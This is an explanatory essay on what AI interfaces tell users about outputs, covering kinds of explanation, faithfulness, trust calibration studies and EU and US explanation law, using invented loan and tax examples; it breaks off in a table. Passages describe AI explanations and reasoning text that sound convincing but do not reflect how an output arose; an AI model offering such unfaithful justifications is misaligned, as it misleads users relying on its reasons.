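# What an AI system should tell its users about an output: reasons, factors, assumptions and limits

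## What an explanation in an AI interface is for

An explanation in an AI interface is anything the interface shows users, besides the output, to help them understand the output and decide what to do about it. The output is the answer, score, recommendation or decision that the system gives the user, such as a credit score of 470 or a paragraph of tax advice. The explanation might be a line under the score, a ranked list of the facts that affected the output, a coloured overlay on a medical image, or a few sentences that a chat assistant adds to its answer. Researchers study all of these under the name explainable AI, or XAI. In *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal say that a good explanation should let a person see which factors caused the output and predict how a change in the situation would have changed it.

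Most users need to decide whether to accept a particular output that may be wrong. An explanation is worth showing if it helps them accept right outputs and reject wrong ones.

### How a system arrives at an output

A scoring model turns recorded facts about a case into a number or a class. Each fact that can affect the result is a factor (technical papers say "feature"). The US Code of Federal Regulations (2022) defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically, based on key attributes of the applicant". The simplest kind is a scorecard, and the software company MathWorks documents how to build one. The developer picks factors such as age and income, sorts past customers into bands for each factor, measures how well the bands separate good borrowers from bad ones, and calculates points for each band. A new customer's score is the sum of the points. Other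 scoring models come from a more general procedure, which Weld and Bansal describe. The developer collects old cases with known results, sets some aside, and runs an algorithm that searches for the settings with the fewest errors on the rest. The developer then tests the model on the cases set aside to estimate how well it will do on new ones. The model may be a short formula, or a neural network that combines millions of factors in ways no person can follow by hand.

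The loan example, which is invented, uses a short formula. A lender computes

score = 560 + 2 × (yearly income in €1,000) − 3 × (debt-to-income ratio in percentage points) − 40 × (number of missed payments)

and approves the loan at 500 or above. The debt-to-income ratio is the share of income that goes to paying debts. The applicant earns €38,000 a year, has a ratio of 42% and has missed one payment. The score is 560 + 76 − 126 − 40 = 470, and the lender refuses.

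A language model has no such formula to print. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece (a word or part of a word), the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. The probabilities come from training on very large amounts of text, followed by further training that makes the answers more useful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in ability have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation at the time of use. Some of that extra computation produces reasoning text, which many models write before the answer and which users see in full, in summary or not at all. The later training also affects how answers look. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) points out that people prefer long, detailed answers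 and that developers train on people's preferences. This probably explains why chat assistants usually add an explanation to an answer, even when nobody asked for one.

In the chat example, also invented, a user asks an assistant how much they can deduct for a 150-square-foot home office. The assistant answers $750. That figure matches a simplified method of the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service. The IRS's *Simplified option for home office deduction* gives the rate as $5 per square foot of home used for business, up to 300 square feet, and 150 × 5 = 750. The same page attaches conditions. The space must serve the business exclusively and regularly, the deduction cannot exceed what the business earned from that use after expenses, and employees cannot claim it at all. So $750 is right for some of the people who might type that question and wrong for others. (Tax rules change,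 and anyone with a real return to file should check the current page.)

### Three people who might read it

The loan officer receives the score of 470 as advice, may know things about the applicant that the formula leaves out, and in many organisations can overrule the score. The decision is about the applicant, who may never see the screen. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, call such people indirect stakeholders and give the example of a patient whose doctor takes clinical notes with the help of a language model. According to Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, the officer risks lending to someone who defaults, while the applicant risks a refusal, or a higher interest rate, on a loan they deserve.

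"Accepting" an output therefore means different things for the officer and the applicant. The officer can follow the score or set it aside. The applicant can only put up with the refusal or contest it, perhaps by correcting a record or applying again after paying down a debt, and needs an explanation that supports those choices. A developer looking for a fault in the formula would need a different explanation. Weld and Bansal make the same contrast between a refused mortgage applicant and the person debugging the system.

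The person who asks a chat assistant for advice both takes it and bears the consequences. They have no training for the task, and no colleague checks the result. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* that lay users have to decide when to accept, question or disregard a model's advice without the procedures that guide experts. The home-office user has to decide whether to enter a number on a tax form based on some fluent sentences supporting it.

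### Five kinds of content

An explanation can contain five kinds of information, and much confusion comes from giving users one kind when they need another. The table's right column gives examples of sentences the lender's interface could display about the refusal.

| Kind of content | Definition | On the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reason | What made the output come out this way and not another, so that changing it would have changed the output | "Without the missed payment, we would have approved the loan." |
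| Factor influence | A number or rank showing how much one factor moved the output away from a stated reference point | "Measured from zero on every factor, the debt-to-income ratio moved the score most." |
| Simplified account | A short description of how the system works in general, true enough for the user to predict its behaviour | "Income raises the score, debt and missed payments lower it, and 500 is enough." |
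| Assumption | Something the output depends on that nobody told the system | "The score is right only if €38,000 is your whole income." |
| Stated limit | A statement of where, how often or in what way the output may be wrong | "Some applicants who score below 500 would have repaid." |

All five sentences are true of the same refusal. The missed payment is a causal reason for the refusal, even though the debt ratio changed the score more. An applicant who hears only about the debt ratio may never learn that the missed payment alone was enough to change the result. How much of this to show, and to whom, depends on the user's task and, in some settings, on legal duties.

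The explanation a chat assistant writes by default may be none of the five. Kim and colleagues define the explanations in their study as details that support the answer, describing why it is correct and not necessarily why the model gave it. Such an explanation is an after-the-fact justification, an argument written after the output exists, with no guarantee that it describes how the output arose. It can still be worth reading, because a user who sees "$5 per square foot, so $750" can check the rate and the multiplication without knowing how the model produced them.

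### Faithful, plausible and useful

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for often confusing the two and insisted on testing them separately. An explanation is useful if it helps users do what they set out to do, such as making a better decision. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats usefulness ("utility") as a separate quality. In practice, an explanation can have one of these three qualities and lack another.

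Suppose the lender's interface gave the applicant's recent change of job as the reason for the refusal. Many people would believe this because lenders do care about steady work, but the formula doesn't use job history. The explanation would be plausible but false, and the applicant might stay in the same job for a year to no effect. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a more serious case, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects how the model reached it. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in such a case.

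An explanation can also be faithful to a model and still look wrong. Weld and Bansal describe a model, built by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Its terms were open to inspection, and one of them showed a history of asthma lowering the risk. Any doctor would find that absurd, but it accurately described the model, which had learned from records in which asthma patients typically received early and aggressive care. A more plausible explanation would have hidden the fault, but because the faithful one looked wrong, doctors could see that the model, despite its high test accuracy, would badly underestimate the danger to an asthma patient who had not had such care.

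An unfaithful explanation can even improve decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as its supposed reasons, but in fact highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon prefer the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and make better choices, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system produced the outputs. The case is far-fetched, but it shows that better decisions do not prove that an explanation is true. Users also cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because if they knew enough about how the model worked to judge that, they would not need the explanation.

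Reasoning text raises the same difficulty. Sun warns that even a coherent chain of steps written before the answer may rationalise it rather than record how the system reached it.

### Why more trust is not a success in itself

Developers often defend an explanation by saying that users trust the system more when they have it. Trust is a user's willingness to depend on the system even though it may turn out to be wrong. Jacovi and Miller add that trust requires risk, so someone with nothing to lose from a bad output is not trusting the system. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other.

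Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an output. Overreliance is acting on wrong outputs, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes underreliance as less studied but potentially as harmful. Trust and reliance usually occur together, but not always. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, note that people may also overrely by mistake or to avoid responsibility for a decision. For example, a loan officer who doubts an AI system's score may follow it anyway to avoid being blamed for the decision.

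Calibrated trust is trust that is high where the system is usually right and low where it is usually wrong. The term goes back to Lee and See, who studied how people work with automated machinery. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) places it between two failures, blind acceptance and blanket rejection. Jacovi and Miller describe a credit model that is right only half the time. If an explanation shows that the model is mostly right about some groups of applicants and mostly wrong about others, a loan officer can follow it for the first set of groups and ignore it for the rest. The officer's average trust in the model need not rise. Jacovi and Miller also count well-founded distrust of a system that cannot do its job as a success.

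Experiments give good reason to be suspicious of a general rise in trust. Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer hard factual questions with help from a fictional assistant, which gave its answers with or without an explanation. When the assistant gave no sources, an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. In both cases, people also felt surer of their final answers. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the direction of these changes matters more than the percentages, which are a poor guide to everyday use. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports a similar result from Steyvers and colleagues, who found that among 301 participants, longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

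In the first set of figures, the explanation raised the share of correct decisions by 11 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the assistant was wrong. It would therefore raise the overall share of correct decisions for any assistant that is right more than about 30% of the time. A defender of explanations could cite this as a benefit, but anything that makes people agree more often with a system that is usually right would also raise the overall share. The gain comes from users deferring to the assistant, so they make worse decisions in the cases where they needed to notice an error.

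Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) observed this sort of deference in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Their 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice from a system that used both photographs and specifications. Some participants could also see the system's separate assessment of each source. Seeing the two assessments agree made people follow the advice more, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Seeing them disagree did not change what people did. Written explanations improved decisions overall, again by making people follow the advice more and not by helping them spot its errors. Evidence from other studies is mixed. Mishra and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which AI advice helped people but explanations added no benefit, and an experiment in which showing the weight of each factor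 led people to accept more right advice without making them worse at overruling wrong advice.

One likely cause is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without weighing its content, an effect that *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) draws from experiments in cognitive science. Jacovi and Miller distinguish this from trust with a proper basis by making the system worse and seeing whether trust falls. If users trust the loan score because the screen looks expensive, they will still trust it after the formula is scrambled. Asking them how much they trust it will not reveal the difference, and the question is not easy to answer. In a study by Ventura and colleagues, 418 participants rated an AI system's judgements of skin lesions and could hardly distinguish their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or likely accuracy.

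Calibrating trust requires that somebody can establish which outputs were right, and Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that for many real decisions nobody can. They imagine a hiker in fog who asks an AI tool for a route. The tool correctly recommends the shorter path, but a storm catches the hiker there without shelter, and the hiker slips and is hurt. The recommendation was trustworthy and the hiker trusted it, but distance was the wrong thing to ask about. The loan has a milder version of the problem, because once the lender refuses, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. The home-office deduction is easier because there is a rule to check the answer against. But if the same user then asks whether to keep working from home or rent an office, no tax page has the right answer, and help with setting out goals and alternatives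 may be more useful than better-calibrated trust.

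## Choosing what to explain, and what the law requires

Few users will read five kinds of explanation under every answer, so whoever writes the interface has to choose. The choice is easier if it starts from what the user can do next, because that settles which questions matter. It takes four steps:

1. Name the user. A role is enough, such as loan officer, refused applicant or person doing their own taxes.
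2. Name the action open to that user, who may be able to accept the output, check it, correct a fact, appeal or ask again.
3. List the questions the user has to settle before taking that action.
4. Show the kinds of content that answer those questions. Leave out the rest, or put it behind a link.

The table gives a starting point for the last two steps. A counterfactual is a statement of what would have had to be different to change the output.

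| The user's question | Content that answers it | Action it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Why this result? | Causal reason, with factor influence if many factors mattered | Overrule the result or appeal against it |
| Why not the result I expected? | Causal reason, put as a counterfactual | Correct a record, or change something and apply again |
| What if my situation changed? | Simplified account | Plan ahead, or ask again with different facts |
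| How sure is this? | Stated limit | Accept the result, check it elsewhere or pass it to a person |
| What is this based on? | Assumption, beside a list of the facts used | Correct a wrong fact or supply a missing one |

The list of facts in the last row shows what information the system had, and users need it to notice what is missing. It is not one of the five kinds.

The loan officer can follow the score of 470 or set it aside. *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter in Google's design guidebook for AI products, explains that people who know what data a model uses can tell when they have a critical piece of information that it lacks. So the officer needs the three facts behind the score and a statement of where such scores tend to go wrong. A counterfactual is more useful to the refused applicant, because "without the missed payment, we would have approved the loan" tells them which record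 to check first.

The home-office user can check the figure of $750 or ask again with more detail. One line, such as "This assumes that you are self-employed and use the room only for business", would help with both. An account of how a neural network produced that figure wouldn't help the user do either.

Naming the action before the questions matters because people's questions are ambiguous. *Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019) observes that someone who asks "why" may only want to know which inputs the system is using. For example, an applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may mean "Did you see my new salary?" Users also look for the same answer in different ways. In earlier work by Lim and Dey, some people who wanted to know how a phone app would behave in a new situation asked a "what if" question, while others tried the situation out and then read the "why".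 The table is therefore a default that designers should expect to adjust after watching real users.

How much to show also depends on how serious a mistake would be. Google's guidebook suggests that a navigation app need not explain its arrival time for a daily commute, but should tell someone driving to catch a flight that its traffic data refreshes only once an hour. For a running app that recommends an evening route, the guidebook advises explaining that the app has no data on street lighting, rather than just warning the runner to be careful. A runner who knows the area can act on that explanation.

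### Existing lists of explanation types

Several organisations and research groups have published lists of what an explanation can contain. Lim and Dey's is the closest to the table above because it consists of questions a user might ask a system. Lim and colleagues define the types. "Inputs" gives the values the system is using for the current case. "What output" gives the present result and the other results the system could have produced. "Certainty" gives the system's level of confidence. "Why" explains why the system produced the result, and "why not" explains why it did not produce another. "What if" gives the result for different inputs, and "how to" gives the changes that would produce a result the user wants.

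Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, extended that list after interviewing designers of AI products. Their question bank adds questions about the system as a whole, such as what data the developer trained it on, how often it is right and how it generally works. It also includes "how to still be this", meaning how far the facts could change without changing the result. That question is useful to someone who has just been approved for a loan and is about to change jobs.

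Both lists put causal reasons and factor influence together under "why". For Lim and Dey, a "why" explanation can be the rules that fired or a set of weights for the factors. Lim and colleagues do distinguish the two elsewhere in the same paper. They call a list of influences causal attribution, and argue that explaining how the result differs from the expected one, and what change would produce the expected result, gives people fewer factors to consider and a greater sense of control.

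The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, and the Alan Turing Institute sort explanations by what an organisation owes the people it makes decisions about. Their guidance, *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), has six types:

- rationale: the reasons for the decision, in plain language
- responsibility: who developed and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review
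- data: what data went into the decision and how the organisation used it
- fairness: what the organisation did to avoid biased or unfair decisions
- safety and performance: how accurate, reliable, secure and robust the system is
- impact: what effects the system may have on the person and on society

Responsibility has no counterpart in Lim and Dey's list or among the five kinds of content. An applicant who wants to appeal still needs to know who is responsible, since even the best causal reason is of little use if they don't know where to send the objection.

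The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took another approach in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The first principle is that a system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs. The second is that the intended users can understand these explanations. The third, which is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness, is that the explanations correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The fourth, "knowledge limits", is that the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident. The second and third principles are tests of quality that apply to any type of explanation, so the list is more useful for judging a draft than for deciding what to put in it.

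Microsoft's guideline 11 for human-AI interaction, *Make clear why the system did what it did*, does not prescribe a type of explanation and tells designers to mix explanation patterns as the situation requires. It is the most cautious of these documents, warning that the mere presence of an explanation raises trust and can lead people to rely on the system even where it could be wrong. It adds that an explanation's content and design determine whether it helps or distracts people. Google's guidebook accepts partial explanations that deliberately leave out whatever is unknown, too complex or not useful. For example, it suggests telling users of a plant-identification app that the app goes by colour, leaf shape and other factors.

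None of these lists has a separate entry for assumptions. The closest entries are inputs and data, which cover what the system received. The gap probably dates from a time when most AI systems got their facts from a form or a sensor, so designers had decided in advance what information the system would have. A language model receives a question in the user's own words and has to guess what the user left out, and a wrong guess can spoil an otherwise correct answer.

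### Whether a reliable system needs explaining

A sceptic could object that none of this is necessary if the system has proved reliable. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex John London (2019) argues that doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did. On this view, careful testing of accuracy matters more than explaining the mechanism, and demanding an explanation could deprive patients of a more accurate system. Some professionals seem to agree. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) cites a survey of legal practice in which effectiveness counted for more than explanation. The pooled analysis that Mishra and colleagues cite also supports the objection, since AI advice helped people and explanations gave no further benefit.

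The objection is convincing for a daily commute. The driver finds out every day whether the arrival time was right, a mistake wastes only a few minutes, and the next trip is much like the last one. The record is less informative when any of those conditions is missing. The pneumonia model that Weld and Bansal describe did well in testing but was dangerously wrong about patients with asthma. The lender's record is incomplete because refused applicants never get the chance to repay. No record, however good, can show that the missed payment on this applicant's file belongs to someone else with the same name.

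An applicant who believes a decision about them is wrong also needs something specific to dispute, and being told that the system is right 95% of the time doesn't provide it.

The objection is still a reason to choose some kinds of content over others. A system's track record is itself something to tell the user, as a stated limit. It applies only to cases like those in the test, so relying on it assumes that the current case is like them. When a system has been reliable but its inner workings are obscure, stating that limit and that assumption may help a user more than a detailed account of the factors.

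### What EU law requires

For decisions about people, the law determines part of what a designer must explain. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

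The case began when a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that trade secret protection meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had. It had disclosed a score and a statement that the calculation gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal.

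An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the law, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had told CK enough. She challenged the city's decision before a court in Vienna, which appointed an expert. The expert thought the company should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her verify all this, the expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this EU law required.

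The Court answered that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step satisfies that duty, because a layperson could not follow either. The company also cannot excuse itself by saying that its system is too complicated to explain. CK must be able to understand which of her data the system used and, in her case, why the real assessment differed from the score she had received. The Court reasoned that a person who does not understand the grounds for a decision cannot effectively exercise the right to give their view on it and contest it.

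The judges also suggested that, for a profile like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For the refused loan, a lender could give such a counterfactual explanation without disclosing its formula: "We scored you on income, debt and missed payments. You scored 470 and needed 500. Without the missed payment you would have scored 510."

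Trade secrets remain protected, but the company has to show the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests case by case. National law cannot rule out access in advance. This also provides a partial check on whether the explanation is true, because a judge can see other people's scores and CK cannot.

The GDPR right applies only where the decision rests solely on automated processing. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court counted a credit score as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so the rule still applies when a loan officer nearly always follows the score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a system's output. The Act must list the system as high-risk, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or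 fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) points out that such legal requirements usually fix the content and a reasonable level of clarity, and leave the presentation to the organisation. An explanation may also address a category, such as the average customer, instead of the individual reader.

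Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026 under the Act as adopted in 2024. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the definition of a high-risk system, so it is open to argument how a postponement would affect the article in practice. Anyone relying on it should check the amended text.

Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the right to an explanation, and Górski concludes that it therefore does not cover credit scoring. Consumer loans instead fall under Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which applies through national laws from 20 November 2026. When a lender assesses creditworthiness by automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must include the logic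 and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also give the lender their own view and ask for a review. One could read the unusual reference to "risks" as a duty to tell applicants how the assessment may go wrong, although a lender will probably prefer a narrower reading.

### What US law requires

For decades, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to a specific statement of the "principal reason(s)". A lender may not simply cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. A lender using a scorecard may choose the reasons by, for example, comparing the applicant's points on each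 factor with the average for applicants who only just passed.

Under the commentary, the lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may give "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. The refused borrower in the loan example could lawfully receive two lines, one about obligations in relation to income and one about past payments, with nothing to show that the missed payment alone had made the difference.

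The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, added in circulars of 2022 and 2023 that lenders cannot use an algorithm's complexity as an excuse for not giving reasons, or tick the closest reason on a sample form when the true one is not listed. The circulars are guidance that the bureau can withdraw, while the regulation is binding unless amended. In November 2025 the bureau proposed amendments to other parts of the regulation, including indirect discrimination, but not to the duty to give reasons.

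Colorado extends a similar idea to jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and public benefits. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, approved in May 2026, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. When an automated system materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the organisation using it must send that person a plain-language notice within 30 days. The notice must describe the decision and the system's part in it, and explain how to learn more about the system and the data, correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The organisation must grant the review as far as is commercially reasonable. A credit notice under federal law can replace the Colorado notice if it contains what the Colorado law requires.

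The statute does not mention principal reasons. They come in with the implementing rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which the department proposed in August. The draft requires specific reasons and rejects a reference to internal standards, as Regulation B does, and then goes further:

- If a reason rests on an inference, the notice must identify both the inference and the data behind it. One example is an employer who guesses an applicant's social class from their job history and address.
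- If a reason rests on a score, the notice must give the score and the data it came from.
- If one fact led to automatic refusal, the notice must name it.
- If the system lacked information, the notice must tell the person what was missing.

An organisation that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons for the system's influence does not comply at all. Explaining them is easy for a lender with a three-factor formula but may be hard for one that uses a neural network, and under this draft the lender bears the consequences if it cannot.

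Even so, the department's own examples set a low standard. A notice that attributes a refusal to "credit score and length of employment" counts as specific enough, although it doesn't tell the person in which direction each factor counted or how much it would have to change.

The rules were still a draft when the department held its public hearing on 26 October 2026, and the attorney general must adopt a final version by 1 January. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to several provisions of a revised draft of 6 October. One provision would require organisations to disclose scores and other inferences when people ask for their data. The Chamber fears that people could use a disclosed score to reverse-engineer the model, and wants organisations to have to disclose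 only the categories of data behind a score. That would protect the lender's formula, but the applicant would not see the score of 470 and could not tell whether the application had narrowly failed or had no chance. Consumer groups led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the department for stronger rules.

Only the attorney general can enforce the notice duties. An organisation usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before any action, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. According to Crenshaw, the department has promised to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations". An organisation would be unwise to count on enforcement being suspended. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports a suspension because the AI company xAI sued in April, but that suit challenged the earlier law that Senate Bill 26-189 replaced.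 *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), dated 20 November, says the new duties begin on 1 January.

California's rules take effect on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they apply to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, and only where a system replaces human judgement in a significant decision. Before using the system, the business must tell people which categories of personal information affect the output and what part the output plays in the decision. Afterwards, people can ask how the system processed their information, including the parameters and the specific output, and how the business used that output. With some exceptions, the business must also offer either a way to opt out beforehand or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

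In the loan example, California's rules do not apply to the lender if the officer understands the score, examines it together with other relevant information and has the authority to decide otherwise. Colorado's rules still apply in that case, because the score affected the outcome.

### The rules compared with the five kinds of content

The table shows what each rule requires an organisation to tell the affected person. The Colorado row includes the draft rules of August 2026.

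| Rule | Causal reason | Factor influence | Simplified account | Assumption | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Can be enough to comply | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Partly: "main elements" of the decision | No | Partly: the system's role | No | No |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Partly: effects on the decision | No | Yes | No | Perhaps: "risks" |
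| Regulation B | Not necessarily | Main factors, without numbers | No | No | No |
| Colorado | Not necessarily | Main factors, without numbers | Partly: the system's role | Partly: inferences and missing data | No |
| California | No | Partly: parameters | Yes, on request | No | No |

No rule requires an organisation to state its system's assumptions explicitly, though Colorado's draft comes close by making employers disclose what a system inferred about someone. No rule clearly requires an organisation to state its system's limits either. Colorado makes developers tell the organisations that use their systems about known limitations, and a human reviewer must have enough information to understand the material ones. The loan officer, but not the applicant, would therefore learn where the score tends to fail.

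These gaps exist because the rules are meant to protect people who are subject to a decision and can't choose whether to rely on the output. The rules do almost nothing for someone who can choose, such as the home-office user. Colorado's statute excludes chat systems that only inform or advise, provided that nobody intends them for consequential decisions and the terms of use forbid that use. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the state's separate chatbot law requires operators to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and forbids them to present its output as equivalent to a licensed professional's service. Neither requirement would make the operator tell the home-office user that the $750 depends on being self-employed.

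### Explanations that satisfy the law and help nobody

Legal scholars have worried that an organisation could meet all these duties and leave people no better off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the point to Edwards and Veale, who argued in 2017 that even an accurate list of influences explains little to people who cannot use it to dispute the decision or get wrong data corrected. A 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber examines this mismatch, now called the "law-XAI translation gap".

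Górski argues that technical explanations of credit scoring give people either too little information, such as the fact that an AI system was involved, or too much, such as weights and formulas with no connection to their own situation. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which the lender complies on paper and the consumer learns nothing they can use. Suppose a lender reports that being 55 contributed 40% to a refusal. The applicant cannot change their age, so a counterfactual explanation that they would have been approved at 50 would not help either. They could act on advice to cancel some credit cards.

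Górski proposes reading the right to explanation broadly, so that it includes a legal justification. The lender would have to describe its grounds and also show that they are acceptable. The Consumer Credit Directive provides a standard, because it limits the assessment to relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances. Under that standard, the sentence about being 55 is useful after all, because an applicant who can't change their age can still ask a regulator why it counted.

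The danger is that a justification can be written for almost any decision. A lender that refused someone because of their postcode could write a plausible paragraph about debt ratios, and the applicant could not tell. Chat assistants produce this kind of after-the-fact justification by default. Górski asks for the justification in addition to the technical explanation, which partly addresses this concern, provided that the lender first establishes what its system did and then defends that. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment supports this approach by requiring an explanation of the principles "actually applied". It also weakens the charge of fiction, since the Court has ruled out the bare formula that Górski complains of and suggested a form of words that an applicant could use.

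Whether applicants would use it is still unclear. Górski argues from legal doctrine, experience of building such systems and user feedback. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts and practitioners what they expect of technical explanations under the GDPR, and used the answers to draw up recommendations for developers. Experts can judge whether a text gives grounds for an appeal, but only a test with refused borrowers would show whether they notice those grounds and act on them.

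## Saying why this output occurred

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a review that draws on more than 250 works from philosophy and psychology, gives the classic test for a cause: C caused E if E would not have happened without C. By this test, the missed payment caused the loan application's rejection, because without it the score would have been 510, enough for approval, instead of 470.

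The simple test can miss causes that work together. An applicant with the same income and debts but two missed payments would score 430. Removing either missed payment raises the score only to 470, which is still a refusal, so neither counts as a cause under this test. A stricter definition by Halpern and Pearl, which Miller recommends to AI researchers, allows several events to form one cause as long as none is superfluous. Under that definition, the two missed payments together caused the refusal. If the lender named only one, the applicant could correct that record and would still be refused.

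### Why this and not that

Miller's first major finding is that people who ask why something happened nearly always want to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller calls the thing that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. People often leave the foil unsaid, although the right answer depends on it. An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" could have any of these in mind:

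- "I expected you to approve me." The missed payment is a good answer, because without it the lender would have approved the loan.
- "You approved my sister." She earns the same and has also missed one payment, but debts take 30% of her income, so she scored 506. The answer is the debt ratio. The missed payment explains nothing here, because both of them have one.
- "You approved me last year." Income and debts were the same then, and there was no missed payment. The answer is the missed payment, and the debt ratio explains nothing.

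Miller illustrates the point with a woman who opens a door because she is hot. Her being hot is a good explanation for someone who expected her to leave the door closed, but a poor one for someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since the heat was a reason to do either.

The first step in writing a causal reason is therefore to decide which alternative to compare the output with. For a refused applicant, approval is a safe default, and the interface can also offer "compared with my last application". A chat assistant can ask the user which alternative they have in mind. A user who asks "Why $750?" might mean "Why not a share of my actual rent?", and the answer is that the figure comes from the simplified method. They might also mean "Why not zero, since I have an employer?", in which case the answer is that the figure is wrong for them.

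Miller concedes that asking people for their foil, the alternative they have in mind, is sometimes impractical, and suggests software could guess it from what would be normal in the situation. Treating the question as "Why this rather than not this?" doesn't solve the problem, because a full answer would have to list every cause. Some philosophers also deny that every "why" question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, think people who are merely curious ask about plain facts and want the whole chain of events. Such a user probably needs a simplified account of the system more than a causal reason.

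### Cause, support and institutional reason

Even with the alternative fixed, an answer to "why" can explain what produced the output, what supports it as correct, or why an institution acted on it. The table gives an invented example of each.

| | Refused loan | Home-office answer |
|---|---|---|
| What produced the output | The missed payment took 40 points off the score and left it below 500 | A computation in a neural network that nobody can read off the answer |
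| What supports it as correct | Past borrowers who scored below 500 repaid less often | The IRS rate is $5 per square foot, and 150 × 5 = 750 |
| Why the institution acted on it | The lender refuses anyone below 500 to limit its losses | The company running the assistant wants quick answers, so it has the assistant reply without asking about employment |

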